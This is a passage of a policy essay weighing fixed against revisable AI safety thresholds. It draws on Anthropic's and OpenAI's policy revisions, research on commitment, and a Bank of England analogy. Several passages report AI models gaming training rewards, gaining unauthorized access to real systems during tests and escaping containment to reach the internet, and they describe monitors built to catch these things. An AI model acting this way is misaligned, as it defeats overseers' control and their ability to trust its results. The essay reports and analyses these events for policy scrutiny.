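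"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision. Anthropic announced the change on its website, discussed it with *TIME* and published its reasons, and Karnofsky wrote a long defense of it the same day. The list of signatories is also weak evidence that people lost trust because of the broken pledge. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and probably wasn't counting on Anthropic to pause.

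The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it as the largest ever. The broken pledge evidently didn't deter investors, who may have preferred a company that had given up a promise to stop working. But the promise was aimed at governments, rivals and worried researchers, and the share price doesn't measure their views.

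One reader of Mowshowitz's post was concerned that campaigners were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more harshly than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had taken safety less seriously from the start. If breaking safety promises draws more anger than making few of them, other companies will learn to promise less.

### How one lapse weakens the next rule

*Breakdown of Will* (2001), by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, sets out a theory of why people break resolutions. It starts from the finding that people and animals undervalue later rewards, with the value falling steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A common formula is *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* the delay and *k* a measure of impatience. As a result, a person can prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, and then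 switch when the smaller one is within reach.

Suppose someone faces the same temptation every week. Giving in brings a reward of 6 at once, and resisting brings 10 a day later. With *k* = 1 and the delay in days, giving in tonight is worth 6 and resisting is worth 10/2 = 5, so the person gives in. But the later weeks are far enough away that resisting still looks better in each of them. Valued from tonight, resisting in all of the next ten weeks would bring a total gain of about 1.3. Someone who sees tonight as a precedent for those weeks loses 1 tonight but gains 1.3 later, and so resists.

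Ainslie calls this kind of commitment a personal rule. It works only as long as the person believes that tonight's choice will affect the later ones. After several lapses, they may lose confidence in the rule and think that resisting tonight makes only half as much difference to what they do later. The temptation is the same, but the expected gain from resisting is now about 0.65, which is less than the 1 they give up, so they give in again.

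For the same reason, people look for exceptions that won't count as precedents, such as a drink at a wedding. Ainslie argues that the safest rules use bright lines, which leave little room for such exceptions. A recovering alcoholic can refuse all alcohol, but a dieter has to eat something and must keep deciding how much is too much. Similarly, a company whose AI threshold uses the words "significantly assist" must keep deciding how much assistance is significant.

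Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole turned this idea into an economic model in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people don't know exactly how strong their willpower is, and later they can't accurately recall how tempted they felt. They do remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their past behavior. A lapse lowers their opinion of their willpower, and someone who expects to fail next week has less reason to hold out today.

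In the model, a lapse damages a person's self-confidence less if they had a good excuse, because a strong-willed person might have lapsed too. Keeping a rule under outside compulsion does little for self-confidence, since a weak-willed person would also have kept it. The model also implies that people who are anxious about what a lapse would reveal may stick to a rule even when breaking it would be sensible, as a miser does with money or a workaholic with work.

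Outsiders can reason about a company in the same way, though they never knew its motives. Suppose they think Anthropic is equally likely to be a firm company, which drops a promise only if the promised rule is bad, or a weak one, which drops a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. They expect a firm company to abandon a pledge to pause 30% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. If Anthropic then abandons the pledge, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it is firm from 50% to 25%, and of the chance that it would keep a similar promise next time from 40% to 25%.

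Those figures are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. If the old rule was so bad that a firm company would also have dropped it 90% of the time, outsiders have learned nothing about the company and should trust it as much as before, which is roughly what Karnofsky asks of them. They would still have learned something about the people who wrote the rule, and about how much to rely on any detailed threshold written years in advance.

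Critics treated the revision as a precedent. Several connected it with an earlier belief that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom recalled employees giving him that assurance in 2022. He says that when Anthropic later led the field, people pointed to the safety policy as the reason to trust it. People dispute whether the company ever made the earlier promise, which Thomas thinks influenced recruitment more than the policy did. But someone who had believed both assurances had now seen both fail, and would be more suspicious of the next one.

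This affected how people received the new policy. When Thomas described Anthropic as committed to reporting the risks of its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and proposed "intending" instead. Mowshowitz agreed and now treats the whole policy as a statement of intentions. Critics might have welcomed the Risk Reports much more warmly as an addition to the old policy, because the reports give outsiders new information.

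Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to motivate Anthropic's staff even without the threat of a pause. Missing a goal that the company's leaders have publicly adopted can still bring embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews. These penalties depend on leaders still caring about the goal, which employees can judge better than outsiders can. The company may therefore lose much more credibility with governments and rivals than with its engineers.

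### Whether people punish a broken promise

The theory predicts that a company that breaks a promise will lose trust, but experiments are needed to measure how much. The best-developed evidence comes from international relations. Political scientists have long argued that a leader's threats are more believable if voters would punish the leader for backing down, a penalty they call an audience cost.

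Michael Tomz tested how people judge a leader who breaks a threat in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that invaded its neighbor. Some read that the US president stayed out of the conflict from the start. Others read that the president threatened to send troops to push out the invader, and then didn't. In both versions the invader took over its neighbor and no American soldier fought, so the only difference was the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat. The penalty grew when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by moving forces into position. People's explanations suggested they were worried about the country's reputation for keeping its word.

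Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz's *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) used a similar scenario but varied the president's explanation. People were much more forgiving when the president said that new information had shown intervention to be a mistake. Voters seem to punish inconsistency partly because they take it as a sign of incompetence or weakness, and a good reason gives them another explanation for it, as excuses do in Bénabou and Tirole's account.

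Anthropic probably cannot claim the same forgiveness. Its explanation includes some new information, such as the ambiguous laboratory trial and the difficulty of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said it had misjudged what the political environment would be like. But Karnofsky said that the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery, and that the revision mainly corrected design flaws. When a company admits it wrote a rule badly, observers may reasonably ask why they should trust its next one. The people in the experiment also had no reason to doubt the president's explanation, while Anthropic's critics know that the company profits from the change.

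Later research suggests that Tomz's penalty may overstate the cost of inconsistency alone. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) showed that some people disapprove of a president for making a threat, even if the president carries it out. Habryka's complaint that Anthropic should never have published its old policy is of this kind. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked at real crises and found that leaders usually avoid clear threats, and that the public cares more about the result than about consistency. On that view, most people will judge Anthropic by whether its models cause harm, and pay little attention to what it promised in 2023.

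Voters in an experiment are also told about the broken promise, whereas in real life they have to notice it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examines what happens when nobody notices a missed target. It follows 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Like safety commitments, these targets were voluntary, public and written years before the result.

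| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared, because the company stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

The media reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices, no worsening in the tone of news coverage or in environmental ratings, and no rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet announcing the targets had brought the same companies better coverage and ratings.

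The comparison is limited because companies miss emissions targets gradually and readers have to look up the failures. By 2020 many companies had also replaced their old targets with more ambitious ones for later years, which may have drawn attention away from the failures. Still, the result suggests that companies lose credibility only when somebody is keeping track. In AI, a small group of researchers, journalists and campaigners follows every edition of Anthropic's policy, so the company suffered damage to its reputation that none of those 320 firms did.

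Companies have an incentive to abandon commitments quietly. Anthropic published its change, explained it and kept the old versions online for comparison, which made it easy to criticize. A company that never publishes the framework it promised gives critics much less to examine. Eight of the twenty companies that signed up at the Seoul summit still had not published one at the end of 2025, and they have received far less criticism than Anthropic. Observers who want companies to be open about abandoning commitments need to be at least as hard on those that let them lapse silently.

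### A threshold the Bank of England outgrew

Central banks also make conditional promises, and one such promise went wrong unusually quickly. In August 2013 the British economy was recovering slowly and unemployment was 7.8%. The Bank of England, under its new governor, Mark Carney, wanted households and companies to borrow and invest without fearing a sudden rise in interest rates. It said it did not intend to raise its main rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, which it forecast would take about three years.

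Unemployment had reached 7.1% by the three months to November 2013. Employers were hiring many more people than the Bank had expected while output per worker hardly grew, so unemployment was falling quickly even though the economy was still weak. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader assessment of how much spare capacity the economy had, and said that any increases in interest rates would be gradual and limited. Figures published that April showed unemployment below 7%, less than a year after the Bank made its forecast.

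The Bank had chosen a measure that seemed closely connected to what it cared about, and the connection did not hold. An AI company has the same problem when its models pass a biology test without becoming much more useful to amateurs. But the Bank had prepared for a mistake better than Anthropic had. It had said from the beginning that it would reconsider at 7%, not automatically raise rates. It had also published three conditions that would end the promise early: a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more eighteen months to two years ahead, signs that the public expected lasting inflation, or a threat to financial stability.

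The Bank of England still lost some credibility. In June 2014, after its governor, Mark Carney, had hinted that rates might rise sooner than investors expected, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", and the nickname stuck. But the main interest rate stayed at 0.5% until August 2016, when the Bank cut it, and the first increase came only in November 2017. Borrowers who had relied on low rates were right to do so, even though the unemployment threshold had failed.

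The Bank gave up a measure but kept the policy it was meant to support. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it downgraded its test for self-replication to a checkpoint but kept its pledge to pause. That change drew much less protest than the February 2026 revision, which kept versions of the company's main thresholds but dropped the pause they were supposed to trigger.

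## The case that flexibility serves motivated reasoning

The Bank of England had no product to sell when it dropped its unemployment threshold, so few people suspected it of wanting the threshold to fail. But an AI company usually studies a threshold most closely when one of its models is about to cross it, and by then the company has paid for the model and wants to release it. It can publish the same amendment with the same explanation whether it has learned more or now wants something else. Defenders of fixed thresholds conclude that the freedom to revise will mostly help companies do what they already wanted.

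### Learning under pressure

This argument applies even to honest people. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments on how people reach the conclusions they want. She found that they need a justification that seems reasonable, but that their wishes affect which facts they remember and which arguments they look for. The bias is therefore small when the evidence is clear and larger when it is mixed.

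The best argument against early thresholds is that the evidence is mixed. Mixed evidence gives a company good reasons to distrust its old threshold and use judgment instead, but it also helps the company justify whatever it prefers.

A small example comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, setting them tasks and rewarding success. Some tasks are faulty and reward cheating, so automated monitors flag suspicious ones for a person to check. Anthropic found that in some cases its reviewers had wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. It didn't say why, and the reviewers may simply have been overworked, since the company had struggled to keep up with the flags that spring. But dismissing a flag also let training continue without the extra work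 that upholding it would have created.

### Why early ignorance can help

A company that sets a threshold years ahead doesn't know which model will cross it or how much money will be at stake. This ignorance, described as a handicap in previous sections, can also make people fairer.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured rider sought $100,000 from the driver. One student played the rider and the other the driver. Both guessed what the judge had awarded and then tried to agree on a settlement, losing money if they took too long.

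When students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, the rider's guess averaged about $18,600 more than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. All the students read the same pages, so the difference came from knowing, while they read, which conclusion would benefit them.

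Staff who judge a finished model are like the students who knew their side from the start, because they read every test result knowing that one conclusion will delay the launch. Someone who drafted the threshold three years earlier had much less evidence, but also less reason to interpret it in a particular way.

Political theorists make a similar argument about constitutions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested that people who can't predict their own future position will choose rules that work reasonably well for everybody. But the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule pointed out in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) that rules that hide from decision makers how they will be affected may also deprive them of information they need to decide well.

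Early ignorance helps a single company less than it helped in the lawsuit experiment. In 2023 Anthropic didn't know how burdensome its thresholds would be, but it knew the burden would fall on Anthropic. A company that can't foresee the burden may also promise too much, which is roughly what critics of the first policy say happened. So early ignorance helps keep a threshold from being too lenient, but not from being too strict.

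The argument works better for a threshold that several companies share. In 2023 nobody knew whose model would first become dangerous at hacking, so no company could have shaped a common rule to hurt a particular rival. By August 2026 OpenAI knew that a strict rule on hacking would affect its own model immediately. The companies that signed up at the Seoul summit could have agreed on common thresholds while nobody knew whose model would be affected first, but they agreed that each would set its own.

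### Which way the revisions went

If companies revise thresholds only because they have learned something, loosening and tightening should roughly balance over many revisions. An honest best guess is as likely to be too lenient as too strict, and a company that expected later evidence to show its threshold was too strict would already have set it looser.

The main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 don't balance.

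| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Passing the self-replication test no longer triggers ASL-3 safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Escape clause extends from extreme emergencies to rivals with weaker safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Staff must show that a model is below a threshold, or treat it as crossed | Tighter |
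| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for models that help state weapons programs | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer tracked | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological weapons, and self-replication, move to a research list without thresholds | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may be reduced if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser |
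| April 2025 | OpenAI | Research list includes models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pledge to pause dropped | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Lower of two AI research thresholds dropped | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Risk Reports cover some unreleased models, and sabotage by AI is added as a danger | Tighter |
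| May 2026 | Anthropic | Novel weapons threshold requires less harm but more ability | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold requires double the fastest earlier pace | Looser |

Nine changes loosened the policies and four tightened them. The count depends on how each revision is divided up, and the changes differ greatly in importance, so the pattern matters more than the total. Most of the looser changes reduced what a company might have to spend or stop doing. Most of the tighter ones concerned what it would study, report or do about models it didn't have yet.

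The main exception is the October 2024 rule that staff must show a model is below a threshold. Seven months later, it required Anthropic to put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. A company that only wanted to escape its commitments wouldn't have written that rule.

The imbalance could also have an innocent explanation. A company that sets its early thresholds low to be safe should expect to loosen them as it learns, and Anthropic described its self-replication threshold in roughly those terms. So the direction of the revisions can't settle on its own whether motivated reasoning is behind them, and defenders of fixed thresholds have to rely on the details of particular changes.

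The May 2025 change to ASL-3 security is suspicious mainly because it took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard. But staff study a standard most closely when they are about to apply it for the first time, so an honest correction would probably have come then too. Anthropic's later treatment of insiders counts slightly in its favor. Its July 2026 policy recommends that companies with models able to automate AI research protect against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. This fits Anthropic's claim that the 2025 change excluded insiders because they mattered little to the particular danger of amateurs making biological weapons. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone.

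OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework is harder to judge. The 2023 framework tracked four dangers, including a model's ability to change people's beliefs, and barred the release of any model that remained above "medium" after safeguards. By early 2025 OpenAI had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed release. In February it kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its developer API while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. Two months later it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

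OpenAI gave a general reason for such choices. Its new framework tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass persuasion probably fails the last test, because it works gradually and people can respond to it. The tests are sensible, but OpenAI already knew which category was causing trouble when it wrote them, and that could have biased its choice of tests.

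Before using the clause about rivals, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than an unexplained exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

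### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the fullest test of the argument, because the company rewrote it repeatedly as its models approached it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case explaining the dangers from a model with harmful goals of its own and how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. A model crossed the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic would then need at least ASL-4 security.

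In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the system card, the technical report published with the model. None of them thought better tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They were well placed to know, but they worked for the company that would benefit from the answer.

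Later that month Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, just as it was becoming hard to show that a model was below it. Williams and Freund note that the company also stopped promising the written case that went with the threshold. Anthropic had already done something close to the required work in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from these models automating research was very low. METR did not conclude that the risk was high. It published two versions of the review in May, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

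By July a single threshold remained, with two ways to cross it. The first was for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in the fastest period without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. For the second, it also had to be plausible that automation had caused much of the increase.

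In the July policy's example, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and, through better methods, gets three times as much from each unit. Its effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

If the company's actual computing power still only triples, its methods would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in a year to supply the remaining growth. That is three years of normal improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra calculates how much labor this would take. Discovering better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, making discoveries three times as fast takes about nine times as much effective labor, because the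 square root of nine is three.

Anthropic said in April that its threshold meant the pace of AI capabilities, not the output of researchers. It chose by far the harder of the two readings to satisfy, under which AI could make its researchers five times as productive without the company crossing the threshold. The original wording, about fitting two years of AI progress into one, supports that reading, so this was probably a clarification. It still shows how much room an ambiguous threshold leaves a company that can settle the ambiguity later.

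### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research substantially, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

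METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

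In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published, Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment or seen the confidential evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended filing for its share sale. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

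Relying on expected progress is the more cautious approach, since a company that waits until it observes a dangerous acceleration may have too little time to prepare. But this approach also let Anthropic accept that it had reached the threshold without conceding that the models in its August report had reached it. An outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more.

A change in the burden of proof made the August wording possible. Under the May 2025 policy, if staff couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the July 2026 wording, the company will consider the AI research threshold met if it determines that progress has doubled. An estimate just below a doubling, with a plausible chance that the true figure was above it, would have counted as crossing the threshold under the old rule but counted as "not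 yet" under the new one.

Honest people could have written that sentence in August, since their best estimate was below two and they gave METR the document that showed their doubts. But they could have described that estimate accurately in two ways, and they gave the public the more reassuring one.

### Whether a fixed line only moves the bias

Karnofsky's main reply is that a rigid consequence only moves motivated reasoning from decisions about the rule to the measurements that trigger it. His example is the pressure he felt to conclude that Anthropic's models hadn't crossed a threshold.

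The November announcement supports him. Under the old policy, crossing the upper threshold would have required either a halt to training or protection against state-backed hackers, which Anthropic doubted it could build in time. Under the new one, it mainly required work the company had already planned, such as security research and Risk Reports. Anthropic made the announcement nine days before it sold shares to the public, and would probably have been more reluctant to make it if doing so had obliged the company to stop training models.

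The August report is evidence against him. No pause depended on whether the figure was above or below two, yet the public wording still favored the lower, more comfortable reading. A company may have other reasons to prefer a lower number, such as to avoid alarming governments or attracting rivals' attention. By November, Anthropic may also have had some reason to prefer a higher number, because investors could see faster research as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety accused it of advertising faster research to investors as an advantage. Removing the consequence from a threshold therefore removes only one source of bias, and the remaining biases can change with the audience.

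The two kinds of bias also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. METR could check a measurement by comparing 1.97 with 2, but no similar calculation can show whether Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it had learned something or because keeping the pledge had become inconvenient. If a fixed threshold does push bias into the measurements, an outsider with access can at least find it there.

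Outside review is difficult because the company controls access to the evidence. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data and interviews with researchers. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published. Before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers.

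The remaining evidence doesn't let readers check the answer. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence is an index of many test scores, and the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. METR's estimate from the same data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed the tasks were. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

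Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. He may well be right that publishing the evidence would speed up the AI race. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would give the same explanation, so the explanation alone can't rule out motivated reasoning.

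Checking also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's models as of July 15 came almost four months later. If those models had had dangerous abilities, the company could have been using them during that time.

### Pauses that no threshold required

Those who favor flexibility can also point out that companies held back in 2026 when no published threshold made them do so.

| When | What stopped | What came before |
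|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Staff undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | They saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could vet them |
| Anthropic, after July's incidents | Hacking tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests |
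| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and testing of its most capable models | An internal model had got around security and reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to the company |

The pause that followed the July incidents became public at the end of August. Anthropic had stopped outside organizations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own tests. It used the time to build a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk tasks remained on hold.

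The disclosure shows that Anthropic's conduct was closer to OpenAI's pause that month than the two companies' statements suggested. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to pause, but Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it had also slowed some of its work. Nolan (2026) writes in *Fortune* that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

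These pauses are weak evidence that companies restrain themselves when it matters. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped after their models had broken out of tests or reached systems they weren't supposed to reach. Both companies had admitted this publicly, so carrying on would have looked reckless. An incident brings both new information and outside pressure, so a company would pause whether it cared only about safety or only about its reputation. OpenAI's September delay adds little, because Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes it to a containment failure.

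It is equally weak evidence that companies act only when caught. A company can learn something new from an incident, and stopping to fix the fault is the right response. A fixed threshold might not have stopped the same work any sooner, because the failures that summer came from badly isolated tests, while the thresholds mostly concerned what a model could do.

Anthropic's actions in February and April are more informative because they came before the incidents and nobody outside was asking for them. The April freeze covered changes to the tasks, not all training, but it still delayed work. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them. The same month, the company began a drive to improve security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

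These efforts also served the business. A model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product, and stolen model weights would be a commercial disaster. The efforts show that Anthropic will accept short-term costs for a benefit it can see, but not what it would do if safety and profit conflicted for a long time. Anthropic also published this account itself, at the end of August, when it had a reason to show that it was careful, and companies rarely disclose the times they considered pausing and didn't.

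During the security drive, Anthropic required each team to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its normal work, which supports the case for fixed rules. It evidently thought that tired engineers with other projects waiting shouldn't decide for themselves when they had done enough.

The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is the best evidence for flexibility. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (more reliable goals and behavior in its models) before training the next generation. It therefore put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for at least six weeks. He stressed that no incident had prompted this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial in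 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

Commenters on that post disagreed about what the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the next few weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. None of them could check the company's training schedule, which would answer the question.

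The delay also followed a month of public pressure. Twenty days earlier Anthropic had said it had met its AI research threshold, and twelve days earlier the Center for AI Safety had published its statement calling the company unsafe. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the laws he wanted Congress to pass. Anthropic therefore had something to gain from the delay besides safety, though this doesn't make the delay insincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside circumstances can force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

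Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The only trigger for this promised pause is the company's own belief, which motivated reasoning affects. The six-week delay has a similar weakness. Anthropic says it is waiting to meet a higher standard, so the delay resembles an if-then commitment made at the last moment. But if training starts in January, readers will need to know what the standard was to judge whether the company met it or lowered it.

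## When a fixed rule beats later judgment

A company that reconsiders an old threshold usually knows more than it did when it set it, but it also has more reason to want a particular answer. Whether it should keep the threshold depends on which difference matters more. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in work on inflation, household savings and the environment. With their models, one can work out when a crude rule does better than an informed but tempted decision maker.

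### Good plans that stop being the best choice

Kydland and Prescott (1977) make the most influential argument for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They show that even a government that cares only about the public good and understands the effects of its policies perfectly can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a rule.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but if people build anyway, its best remaining option is to pay for dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. Patents are similar. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less.

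The general argument needs two periods. The government sets a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and people respond with decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Together these determine how well off society is, *S*. When the government chooses π₂, it treats *x*₁ as settled, because people have already acted. But people chose *x*₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be. A government planning from the start would therefore take into account an extra term:

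∂*x*₁/∂π₂ × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)

The part before the brackets measures how much the expected later policy changes people's early behavior. The part inside measures how much that early behavior matters to society, both directly and through its effect on later behavior. A government that waits until the later period to choose its policy ignores this term. That is harmless only if the term is zero, which happens when expectations don't change early behavior or when the change has no overall effect on society.

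An AI threshold can fail in the same way even without motivated reasoning. Staff who expect the company to waive a threshold have less reason to finish the safeguard on time. If the model is ready before the safeguard, releasing it with weaker protection may be the best option left, just as building the levees was. The company would have done better if its staff had believed from the start that it would not waive the threshold.

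Kydland and Prescott do not blame the problem on policymakers being "stupid or evil". They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks one, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, Congress could pass rules on taxes and the money supply that took effect only after two years. Anthropic's procedure for amending its policy included no such delay.

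They also simulated a government that repeatedly re-estimates how firms respond to an investment tax credit and rewrites the credit each time. In one run, rewriting helped for two rounds, but performance then worsened, and the economy ended up further from its targets than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. Firms adjusted to each new rule, so the government was always working from their reaction to the previous one. A company that redrafts its thresholds every few months could similarly confuse the people who plan around them, although nobody has measured this.

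The Federal Reserve economist Orphanides (1999) later studied a model with the same underlying problem but more realistic assumptions about inflation. He found that when discretion also allows useful flexibility, a rule is best only in some circumstances.

### Temptation and private information

Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside, but the case for revising AI thresholds depends on learning something new. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) combines learning and temptation in one model. It represents a person as two selves. The earlier self decides how much freedom to give the later self, who divides a sum of money between spending now and saving.

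Unlike the earlier self, the later self knows how badly it needs money this year and gives too little weight to the future. The earlier self wants to maximize θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where θ is this year's need for money, *c* is spending, *k* is saving, and *U* and *W* are the satisfaction that spending and saving bring. The later self maximizes θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), where β is less than 1. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation to spend.

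If an outsider could verify the person's need, a contract could allow more spending in bad years and less in good ones, with no conflict between commitment and flexibility. The conflict exists because only the later self knows how great the need is, and a tempted person can always say that this is a bad year. The same problem arises when a company says that confidential test results show its threshold is too strict.

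The solution is simplest with two levels of need. Suppose money is worth one and a half times as much in a bad year as in a good one, so the ratio of good-year to bad-year need is ⅔. If β is below ⅔, the earlier self should allow no choice and fix the same level of saving for good and bad years. If β is a little higher, it should allow a choice but accept more spending than it would like. If β is close enough to 1, it can allow the choice and still get exactly the result it wanted. In general, the earlier self should allow less flexibility as the disagreement between the two selves grows relative to the range of possible needs.

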